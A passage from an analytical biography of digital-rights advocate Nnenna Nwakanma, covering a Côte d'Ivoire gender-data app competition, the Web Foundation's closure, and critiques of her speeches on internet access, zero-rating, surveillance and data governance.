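| Mafubo (first prize) | Registers pregnant women, books appointments and helps hospitals plan beds | Looking for money; in talks with the women's ministry |
| Health Pass + Mousso (second) | Jewellery with a code that doctors scan to see medical information | Not stated |
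| Dblamou (third) | Maps anonymous reports of gender-based violence | Running; in talks with the women's ministry |
| Agro.Gender | Collects farming data separately for women and men | Had won a prize at the UN climate conference in Marrakech |
| Kalanda | Answers questions about sexual and reproductive health by text message | Running, with 13,300 registered users |
| SuperAya | Shows girls how successful women reached their careers | Not stated |

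Other teams took on problems that official statistics rarely cover. Devlogy wanted to alert schools and parents when marks looked manipulated, to help detect teachers who gave girls better grades in exchange for sex. One of the Wikimedia teams translated legal advice on subjects such as forced marriage into Dioula, Bété and Baoulé, with audio and video.

Some of these tools would have been useful without producing much gender data. A bracelet that stores one woman's medications adds nothing to national statistics unless somebody also collects the records, and Johnson mentioned this only as a possibility. Dblamou was closer to the purpose of the competition, but its map shows where people report violence, which may not be where violence is most common. Cerco planned something similar that would record the location of each anonymous report. In a small village, that could be enough to identify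 the woman.

The members of Cerco, who had grown up in the city, told the foundation that before the competition they hadn't known how little say women had in some regions, according to the Web Foundation's *Inside scoop* (2016). The foundation had initially thought that Côte d'Ivoire lacked reliable gender data, but a member of another team, Maya, was struck by how much there was and thought the challenge was to popularise it. Both could be right if the data existed but was incomplete and hard to obtain.

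The competition went over its original budget, and Vaughn advised anyone planning a similar one to set aside $250,000, ten times what the winners received. She also admitted that the organisers could do little for the teams afterwards beyond the prize money. That is a serious flaw, because an app for maternity wards needs years of maintenance and the cooperation of hospitals.

It is unclear whether any of the projects lasted beyond January 2017. Mafubo may have had the best chance, because a women's non-profit of the same name was probably behind the team and could have carried on the work. Apata (2016) wrote *The case for gender data from Côte d'Ivoire* as that non-profit's president. Nwakanma's modest description of the competition as "a first step in raising awareness" is about right, judging by those first six months.

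### Her departure and the foundation's closure

Nwakanma left between 2022, when MyData still listed her as Chief Web Advocate, and September 2024, when the foundation closed. Neither she nor the foundation seems to have announced or explained her departure. She may have left during the search for a new chief executive or stayed until the end.

Berners-Lee and Leith announced the foundation's closure on 27 September 2024, only a few days before it took effect. They gave two main reasons in their letter (Web Foundation, 2024). The first was that nearly 70 percent of the world's people were now online and many other organisations were defending users' rights. The second was that they had decided Berners-Lee should concentrate on Solid, his system for letting people control their own data, including who may use it. They did not mention money, although an organisation that depended on grants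 must have considered it.

The second reason is more convincing than the first. If nearly 70 percent of people were online, more than 30 percent were not, and the foundation had hired Nwakanma to bring them online. Solid may give people more control over their data, but it doesn't help those who can't afford a connection.

### Awards, boards and independent work

Her best-known honour came while she was at the foundation. On 8 August 2018 Apolitical, a company that runs a network for public servants, published its first list of the 100 most influential people in digital government. Its journalists chose from more than 500 nominations by over 130 experts, considering how often each person was nominated, what they had achieved and their power to make further reforms. Pulse named Nwakanma among the Africans on the list, which also included Berners-Lee. Apolitical's own article about the list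 does not mention her, but given Pulse's report there is little reason to doubt that she was included.

Her place on Apolitical's list shows that she was well known among specialists, but it doesn't measure her influence. The Internet Society describes the honour slightly differently, listing her among the 100 most influential people in "Digital Governance". That term usually means the rules for the internet, whereas Apolitical's list was about governments using technology in their own work. Her later biographies also list her among the "100 Most Influential Africans of 2021", without saying who chose them.

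She was also offered a seat on the board of the dotAfrica Foundation before she left the World Wide Web Foundation. The dotAfrica Foundation, a non-profit newly established in Mauritius, was to support Africa's internet community and spend its surplus money on development projects. She published part of the offer letter on Facebook, according to Development Diaries' *Nigeria*, which still called her Chief Web Advocate. She hadn't yet replied, and it is not known whether she accepted.

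Her connection with the CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva organisation that helps victims of cyberattacks, is even less clear. The institute published a biography of her without giving her a role, so she could have been an adviser or just a speaker at an event. The text is nearly identical to MyData's, but adds that she was "recently nominated expert" for the UN's advisory body on artificial intelligence. The UN set up that body in 2023, so the biography probably dates from about then. There is no sign that she was appointed. The biography doesn't mention the Web Foundation, but this is weak evidence that she had left, because the main text of MyData's version didn't mention it either, and she used that version while she still worked at the foundation.

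eLearning Africa's website, which now advertises a conference in May 2027, still lists her as Chief Web Advocate of the World Wide Web Foundation, which closed in 2024. The undated profile from SwissCognitive, a Swiss network for artificial intelligence, is more likely to be recent. It describes her as a "Digital Policy, Advocacy and Cooperation Strategist" and names no employer. She has most likely gone back to working independently, as she did before 2013, but none of her work from 2025 or 2026 can be dated with confidence.

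## What has she argued for in public, and how well do the arguments hold?

### Women, education and work

In her public arguments, Nwakanma treats the internet as a way to improve people's lives. She already held this view in October 2009, when she called herself a human development activist in an eLearning Africa interview published by DVV International. She thought that ignorance, illiteracy and the exploitation of religious belief led to human-rights abuses, political instability and discrimination against women, and that technology could counter these problems by supporting education and better government.

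Nwakanma argued that women had the most to gain from online learning because it would give them qualifications and help them educate their children. She thought they could also use technology to run businesses, take part in government and turn oral traditions into written and digital records. She called technology "the best thing that can happen to a woman", reasoning that women do several things at once, so a good connection at home would multiply what they could do.

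She limited this claim to women with the skills to use the connection well. In 2009 many African women had neither the skills nor a connection at home, so the first to gain would have been women who were already educated. Her argument is also stronger for education than for income, because an online course can partly make up for a missing teacher, but a business also needs customers, capital and electricity. She gave no figures for gains in education or income.

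Nwakanma said that women sent home to work during the pandemic were more likely to lack a connection, a device or the necessary skills. They also had to teach their children, she said, which doubled their work. She made these points in *My call is to join forces to co-create a global digital compact*, an interview from about 2022 with Missions Publiques, an organisation that runs citizens' debates. Her account suggests that a connection at home could increase a woman's duties as well as her capacity.

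By then she relied less on access alone. In 2019 she gave GalTalksTech a formula, REACT, for rights, education, access, content and targets. She put rights first because women's place in technology was "a right, not 'help'". Twenty years earlier she would have named coding as the most important skill for a woman in technology, but now she named leadership, followed by business and communication.

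The targets were a useful addition, because the gap between men and women was large. She told Missions Publiques that men were 21 percent more likely than women to be online, and 52 percent more likely in the least developed countries. These figures are relative, so if 50 percent of women were online, a 21 percent gap would mean that about 60 percent of men were. She added that the gap in the poorest countries was still widening, so getting more people online would not close it without other measures.

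### Bali, October 2013

Nwakanma spoke for civil society at the opening of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Bali on 22 October 2013. A few months earlier Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had revealed how widely the agency and its allies monitored the internet. The organisers gave 18 speakers about six minutes each, according to the IGF's *Opening Ceremony* (2013).

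Nwakanma said that internet governance was moving further away from human rights and had to put them back at the centre. She asked the participants to start measuring how well they had kept their promises about multistakeholder participation, and reminded them that the purpose of it all was to reduce poverty and improve health and education. According to the text that the Web Foundation (2013) published, 25 internet users and citizen journalists had been killed and 157 imprisoned in the previous year. Since May 2012, 24 countries had passed rules that could restrict speech online, violate privacy or punish people for what they posted.

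APC compared the speeches and found that most, like hers, put human rights at the centre. The Indonesian and Azerbaijani ministers didn't mention them. Azerbaijan had hosted the forum the year before, and international organisations were reporting repeated violations of free expression there. Since a government could host the forum without respecting the rights discussed at it, Nwakanma's request for measurement was more useful than another declaration would have been.

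Her most striking claim, for which she gave no source, was that a basic broadband plan cost the average African almost two thirds of a monthly income. If all internet access had cost that much, hardly anyone could have afforded to be online, yet six months later she put the share of Africans online at 16 percent. The figure most likely compares the price of a fixed line at home with average national income per head. Many people went online more cheaply by buying small amounts of mobile data or using a cybercafé, as her father had. The figure is good evidence that home broadband was a luxury, but it overstates what it cost an African to get online.

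### São Paulo, April 2014

Brazil's government was among the angriest about Snowden's revelations. At the UN in September 2013, President Dilma Rousseff condemned the surveillance, and in Bali her communications minister complained that the internet was open in everything except its governance. In April 2014, Brazil hosted NETmundial, a conference in São Paulo on the future of internet governance.

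Nwakanma gave a keynote speech at NETmundial on 23 April 2014, again for civil society, alongside Rousseff, Tim Berners-Lee and Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers. The Web Foundation published the text as *Nnenna Nwakanma delivers keynote speech at opening ceremony of NETmundial* (2014). She said that two thirds of the world's people were offline, and more than 90 percent in the 49 least developed countries. The world figure was somewhat too high. A UN official had said in Bali that nearly 40 percent would be online by the end of 2013, and Nwakanma later put the offline share for 2014 at almost 60 percent.

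Rousseff signed the Marco Civil into law during the conference. Nwakanma explained on the podcast So This Is My Why that the law was meant to give citizens the same rights online as offline. The host mentioned fierce opposition from telecoms companies, which wanted to charge more for content that used more bandwidth. In her speech, Nwakanma congratulated the Brazilians on the law and defended net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic equally. With the World Cup two months away, she compared internet users to football fans, who should be free to support any team.

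She also asked her audience to think of the internet as "public commons", something that a community shares and looks after. The idea was familiar from FOSSFA, which named its conference after a common grazing ground. Her reason was that the internet was becoming the main way of creating wealth, so everyone needed a share in it.

The word "commons" fits the web's basic standards, which Berners-Lee gave away and anyone can use without leaving less for others. It fits cables and masts much less well, because they have owners, cost money and slow down when too many people use them. The Alliance for Affordable Internet relied on competition and private investment to get networks built. Shared standards and private networks can coexist, but calling the internet a commons doesn't help a government decide who should pay for a mast in a village that no company wants to serve.

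#### Who pays, and who takes part

Nwakanma suggested that part of the regular fee people pay to register a web address could go to the organisations and meetings that make internet policy. She put this tentatively, as her "leaning".

The idea was more practical than the Digital Solidarity Fund's 1 percent levy, which each public body had to adopt for itself, because the domain-name system already collects fees. It would also give the IGF a steadier income than the donations it depends on. The main drawback is that the forum would rely on the domain-name industry, whose business it discusses. She wanted global, regional and national meetings all to receive some of the money, but did not say who would divide it.

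The money matters because critics often complain that multistakeholder forums favour the well-funded. Anyone may attend, but somebody has to pay for flights and staff. Nwakanma partly shared this complaint. She had described what it took an African campaigner to reach the Geneva summit, and in São Paulo she said that the multistakeholder approach was becoming "muddled" and losing its meaning. She asked for meaningful participation from developing countries and an end to "one stakeholder hijacking the process", though she didn't name the stakeholder.

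The problem remained ten years later. Digital Watch's *Process coordination* reports that participants in a session at NETmundial+10, the 2024 follow-up conference, said overlapping forums raised costs and made it hard for people from poorer countries to take part. GISWatch's *Global Information Society Watch* (2024), a collection of civil-society reports, discusses "the failing multistakeholder system" and how to revive it.

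Nwakanma remained loyal to the IGF without admiring it much. In *Because I am involved*, an essay on a UN panel's 2019 report about digital cooperation, she wrote that the forum, like the UN, had too little money, "not much teeth to bite" and no ability to take decisions and carry them out. But she saw no better option. Jimson Olufuye, who represents African technology businesses, made nearly the same diagnosis. In *Netmundial+10 projecting the benefit of multistakeholderism*, he wrote that the forum's only challenge was poor funding and a lack of power to make decisions.

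It would be sensible to pay for poorer participants to attend before giving the forum real powers. While the forum decides nothing, a company that sends twenty people gains contacts and influence but cannot outvote anyone. If governments gave the forum real powers, unequal attendance would matter far more. NETmundial+10 also tried to improve the procedures, with 13 guidelines and 12 steps for running a multistakeholder process. The guidelines are not binding, so whoever runs a process can ignore them. In a joint submission from ARTICLE 19 (2025), a free-expression organisation, civil-society groups asked for the approach to be developed further and used in negotiations between governments too.

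In the same essay, Nwakanma asked what would make "digital cooperation" last when the Digital Solidarity Fund had ended and NETmundial had lost momentum. She also noted that the panel had not acknowledged geopolitics, and asked why the forces that governed trade, arms and finance would not govern technology too. This is one of her best points, but she doesn't answer it in her hopeful ending, which is about the optimism of the half of the world not yet online. On her first question, things have gone slightly better than she feared. UN members adopted a Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and NETmundial+10 reaffirmed the 2014 principles that year, though both are agreements on paper, as the earlier ones were.

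### The Hague, April 2015

Her most forceful speech opened the Global Conference on Cyberspace in The Hague on 16 April 2015. Many in the audience were officials responsible for security. She demanded "all of the people, all of the Internet, all of the time", which is also the title of the full text published by the Web Foundation (2015).

#### Zero-rating

The words "all of the Internet" were aimed at zero-rating, the practice of letting customers use certain online services without counting the data against their allowance. Facebook, a member of the Alliance for Affordable Internet, was offering such packages in several developing countries. Nwakanma dismissed the practice in one sentence: "Zero-rating a few services is not sustainable."

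Supporters of zero-rating see it as a first step. People who can't afford data, or don't know what they would use it for, can start with free messages, health advice or an encyclopaedia and buy full access later. The operator eventually gains paying customers, so nobody has to subsidise them permanently.

Nwakanma did not explain her objection, but there are good reasons for it. A company pays for free data only as long as this helps its business. The package also favours the services inside it, so a small African website that costs money to visit has to compete with a foreign one that is free. This conflicts with the net neutrality she had defended in São Paulo.

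The strength of her argument depends mostly on how many users are new to the internet and go on to buy full access. If most were already online, the package mainly steers existing customers towards certain companies. If many are newcomers who soon move on to full access, it is a cheap way of bringing people online, and banning it would keep some of them off. She offered no evidence on this in the speech. Cheaper access to the whole internet is clearly better for the people who get it, but it depends on slow changes to telecoms rules, while zero-rated services were available at once. Her argument is therefore good against zero-rating as a replacement for affordable access, but much weaker against it as a stopgap.

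#### Surveillance

Her position on surveillance became more exact over the three speeches. In Bali she rejected "unwarranted" surveillance. In São Paulo she said "No to surveillance" without qualification and ended by thanking Snowden. In The Hague she said that security and privacy could coexist, and gave twelve tests for deciding when surveillance was acceptable.

Surveillance had to be legal, necessary and proportionate, with a legitimate aim that it was able to achieve. Governments should be transparent, follow due process, accept public oversight and notify the people they had watched. They should also keep communication systems secure, have safeguards for cooperation with other countries and prevent illegitimate access to the data.

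The list follows "Necessary and Proportionate", a set of 13 principles that privacy and digital-rights organisations launched in 2013, although she didn't name them. She left out one principle, "competent judicial authority", which requires an independent judge to approve surveillance. She also left out the right to an effective remedy, which the organisations had combined with the principle on illegitimate access. She may only have been shortening the list for a speech, but leaving out the judge is a serious weakness, because an intelligence agency could then claim to follow due process on the grounds that its own lawyers had approved a request.

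Governments have a good argument for some surveillance. The UN official in Bali, Thomas Gass, accepted that national security and crime could justify it if it was exceptional and "narrowly tailored", and Nwakanma's tests allow for that. Bulk collection, where an agency stores the communications of people it doesn't suspect, is a harder case. Its defenders argue that an agency can't search for a suspect's old contacts unless somebody has kept the records, and can't know in advance whose records it will need. They also say that openness helps the people agencies are looking for.

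The argument about openness justifies keeping suspects' names secret, but not the law itself. Nwakanma's strongest objection was to bulk collection "with laws made and enforced in secret", because citizens can't challenge or change a law they have never seen. Her test of notifying users is less convincing as she stated it, since a warning would ruin an ongoing investigation. The 13 principles deal with this by allowing a delay. The usefulness of old records would have to be shown case by case. Even if they sometimes help, a programme that collects everyone's data by default would be very hard to justify under her tests of necessity and proportionality.

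She supported her warning with a figure from the Web Index, the foundation's own survey of more than 80 countries. The share of countries with weak or non-existent legal protection of privacy had risen from 63 to 83 percent in a year. A fifth of the countries are unlikely to have weakened their laws so quickly. Much of the rise probably came from stricter judgements after the Snowden leaks showed how little some existing laws protected. The high level is still worrying, but the increase is poor evidence of a sudden decline in legal protection.

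Later in 2015, in an interview for the Internet Days conference in Stockholm, which the Web Foundation republished, she sorted African countries into three groups by their progress over five years and warned of "excuses of terrorism". She said Mauritius, Rwanda, Kenya, Nigeria and Cape Verde were improving; Cameroon, Togo, Angola and Namibia were stuck; and Gambia, Zimbabwe, Egypt, Ethiopia and Burundi were in danger. She had been asked about online freedom, but her groups combined access, rights and citizen participation. A government could do well by laying cables while it silenced its critics, so the list isn't a reliable guide to freedom of speech.

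### Access as a right

Nwakanma said on *So This Is My Why* that internet access should be a human right, though she admitted that the UN had not gone that far. Her main argument is that people need the internet to exercise other rights, such as education and free expression. The pandemic strengthened this argument because work, school and public information moved online for many people.

A possible objection is that the internet is only a means, and means change. Her father needed a post office to exchange letters with the world before he needed email, but nobody would now call post offices a human right. The case also depends on what the right would require. A right not to be cut off is easy to defend, because it costs a government almost nothing. It would forbid internet shutdowns, each of which, she told GalTalksTech, made her feel that a year of her work had been wiped out. A right to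 be connected would require networks, electricity and subsidies in places where governments have not yet provided clean water, so it is better understood as a goal, at least in the poorest countries.

Africa has moved towards that goal. Brookings' *Advancing digital inclusion in Africa* (2025) put the share of Africans with internet access at 38 percent, the lowest of any continent. Mactar Seck gave the same share in Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #29 Multistakeholder Engagement in Africa’s WSIS+20 Review* (2025), up from 2.6 percent in 2005. Access has more than doubled from the 16 percent Nwakanma gave in São Paulo about eleven years earlier, growing by roughly two percentage points a year. At that pace, Africa would need about 16 more years to reach 70 percent, which was about the world average when the Web Foundation closed.

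In about 2022 she said that only 22 percent of the continent had "meaningful" access, by which she meant that people also had a suitable device and a fast enough connection. This figure is lower than the others but doesn't contradict them, and it suggests that many of the people counted as online could do little online.

The slow growth fits but doesn't prove her view that high prices were the primary barrier. Electricity is as basic a requirement as low prices. Digital Watch's *African priorities for the Global Digital Compact* reports that Moctar Yedaly, director of the Africa hub of an international forum on cyber expertise, said in a webinar that nothing could really happen without electricity. Nwakanma had heard the same from her consulting clients in 2009.

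She illustrated the point for Missions Publiques with a story about a development worker who bought a washing machine for some African women after seeing them walk a long way to wash clothes in a river. Months later the women were still walking to the river, where they had put the machine on the bank and were beating their clothes against it. Their village had no electricity or running water, and they liked the walk because it gave them time to talk. The story sounds more like a parable than a report, but it is a good warning to anyone who expects access alone to change people's lives.

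Nwakanma has argued that the people affected by a policy should help make it, and she supported citizens' debates on the Global Digital Compact. These debates partly address the complaint about well-funded forums, since the organisers can choose ordinary people and pay their costs. However, the debates help only if governments listen to them, which they are not obliged to do.

### Data and artificial intelligence

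Early on, Nwakanma argued for open data. In *5 Q’s for Nnenna Nwakanma* (Kostura, 2016), she said that using open data to involve citizens in government required governments to publish the data, journalists or campaigners to use it, and citizens who felt able to act on it. Africa was still weak on all of these. The foundation's Open Data Barometer, which covered more than 90 countries, ranked Kenya highest in sub-Saharan Africa, at 42nd, with a score of about 30 out of 100. Only two of the datasets it examined in the region were truly open, and both were Nigerian.

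She wanted governments to spend more on statistics and companies to publish useful data, for example on the use of mobile money. This is reasonable for totals, which show where services are missing without revealing anyone's payments. The argument is weaker for individual records, which could reveal those payments, and she didn't distinguish between the two in the interview.

Later she talked more about protecting data. In the Digital Watch webinar, probably from 2025, she criticised the humiliating amount of information Africans must give when applying for visas to Western countries. She wanted Africans to control their own data and proposed "dignity" as a measure of success. She also favoured a digital identity that would work across the continent, so that people could move and use services more easily.

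A shared identity system would be convenient, but it would also let officials connect records that are now separate. Keeping the data in Africa protects people from foreign companies and governments, but not from their own. Her tests from The Hague would be a good starting point for deciding who may search such a system. The only hint of her view on data rules in general is in Digital Watch's *Internet Data Governance and Trust in Nigeria* (2023), a machine-generated summary that attributes to her the opinion that the rules should encourage innovation rather than stifle it.

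She doesn't seem to have made any substantial public statement on artificial intelligence between 2019 and 2026. She told Missions Publiques that people were afraid of it and didn't know how to engage with it, so their concerns had to be understood. In the webinar she introduced herself as an "AI global ambassador" and said she was in Italy because the Pope had invited her to talk about AI, but she didn't say what she would tell him. That title may come from SwissCognitive, an AI network whose profile of her lists eight areas of expertise, not including AI.
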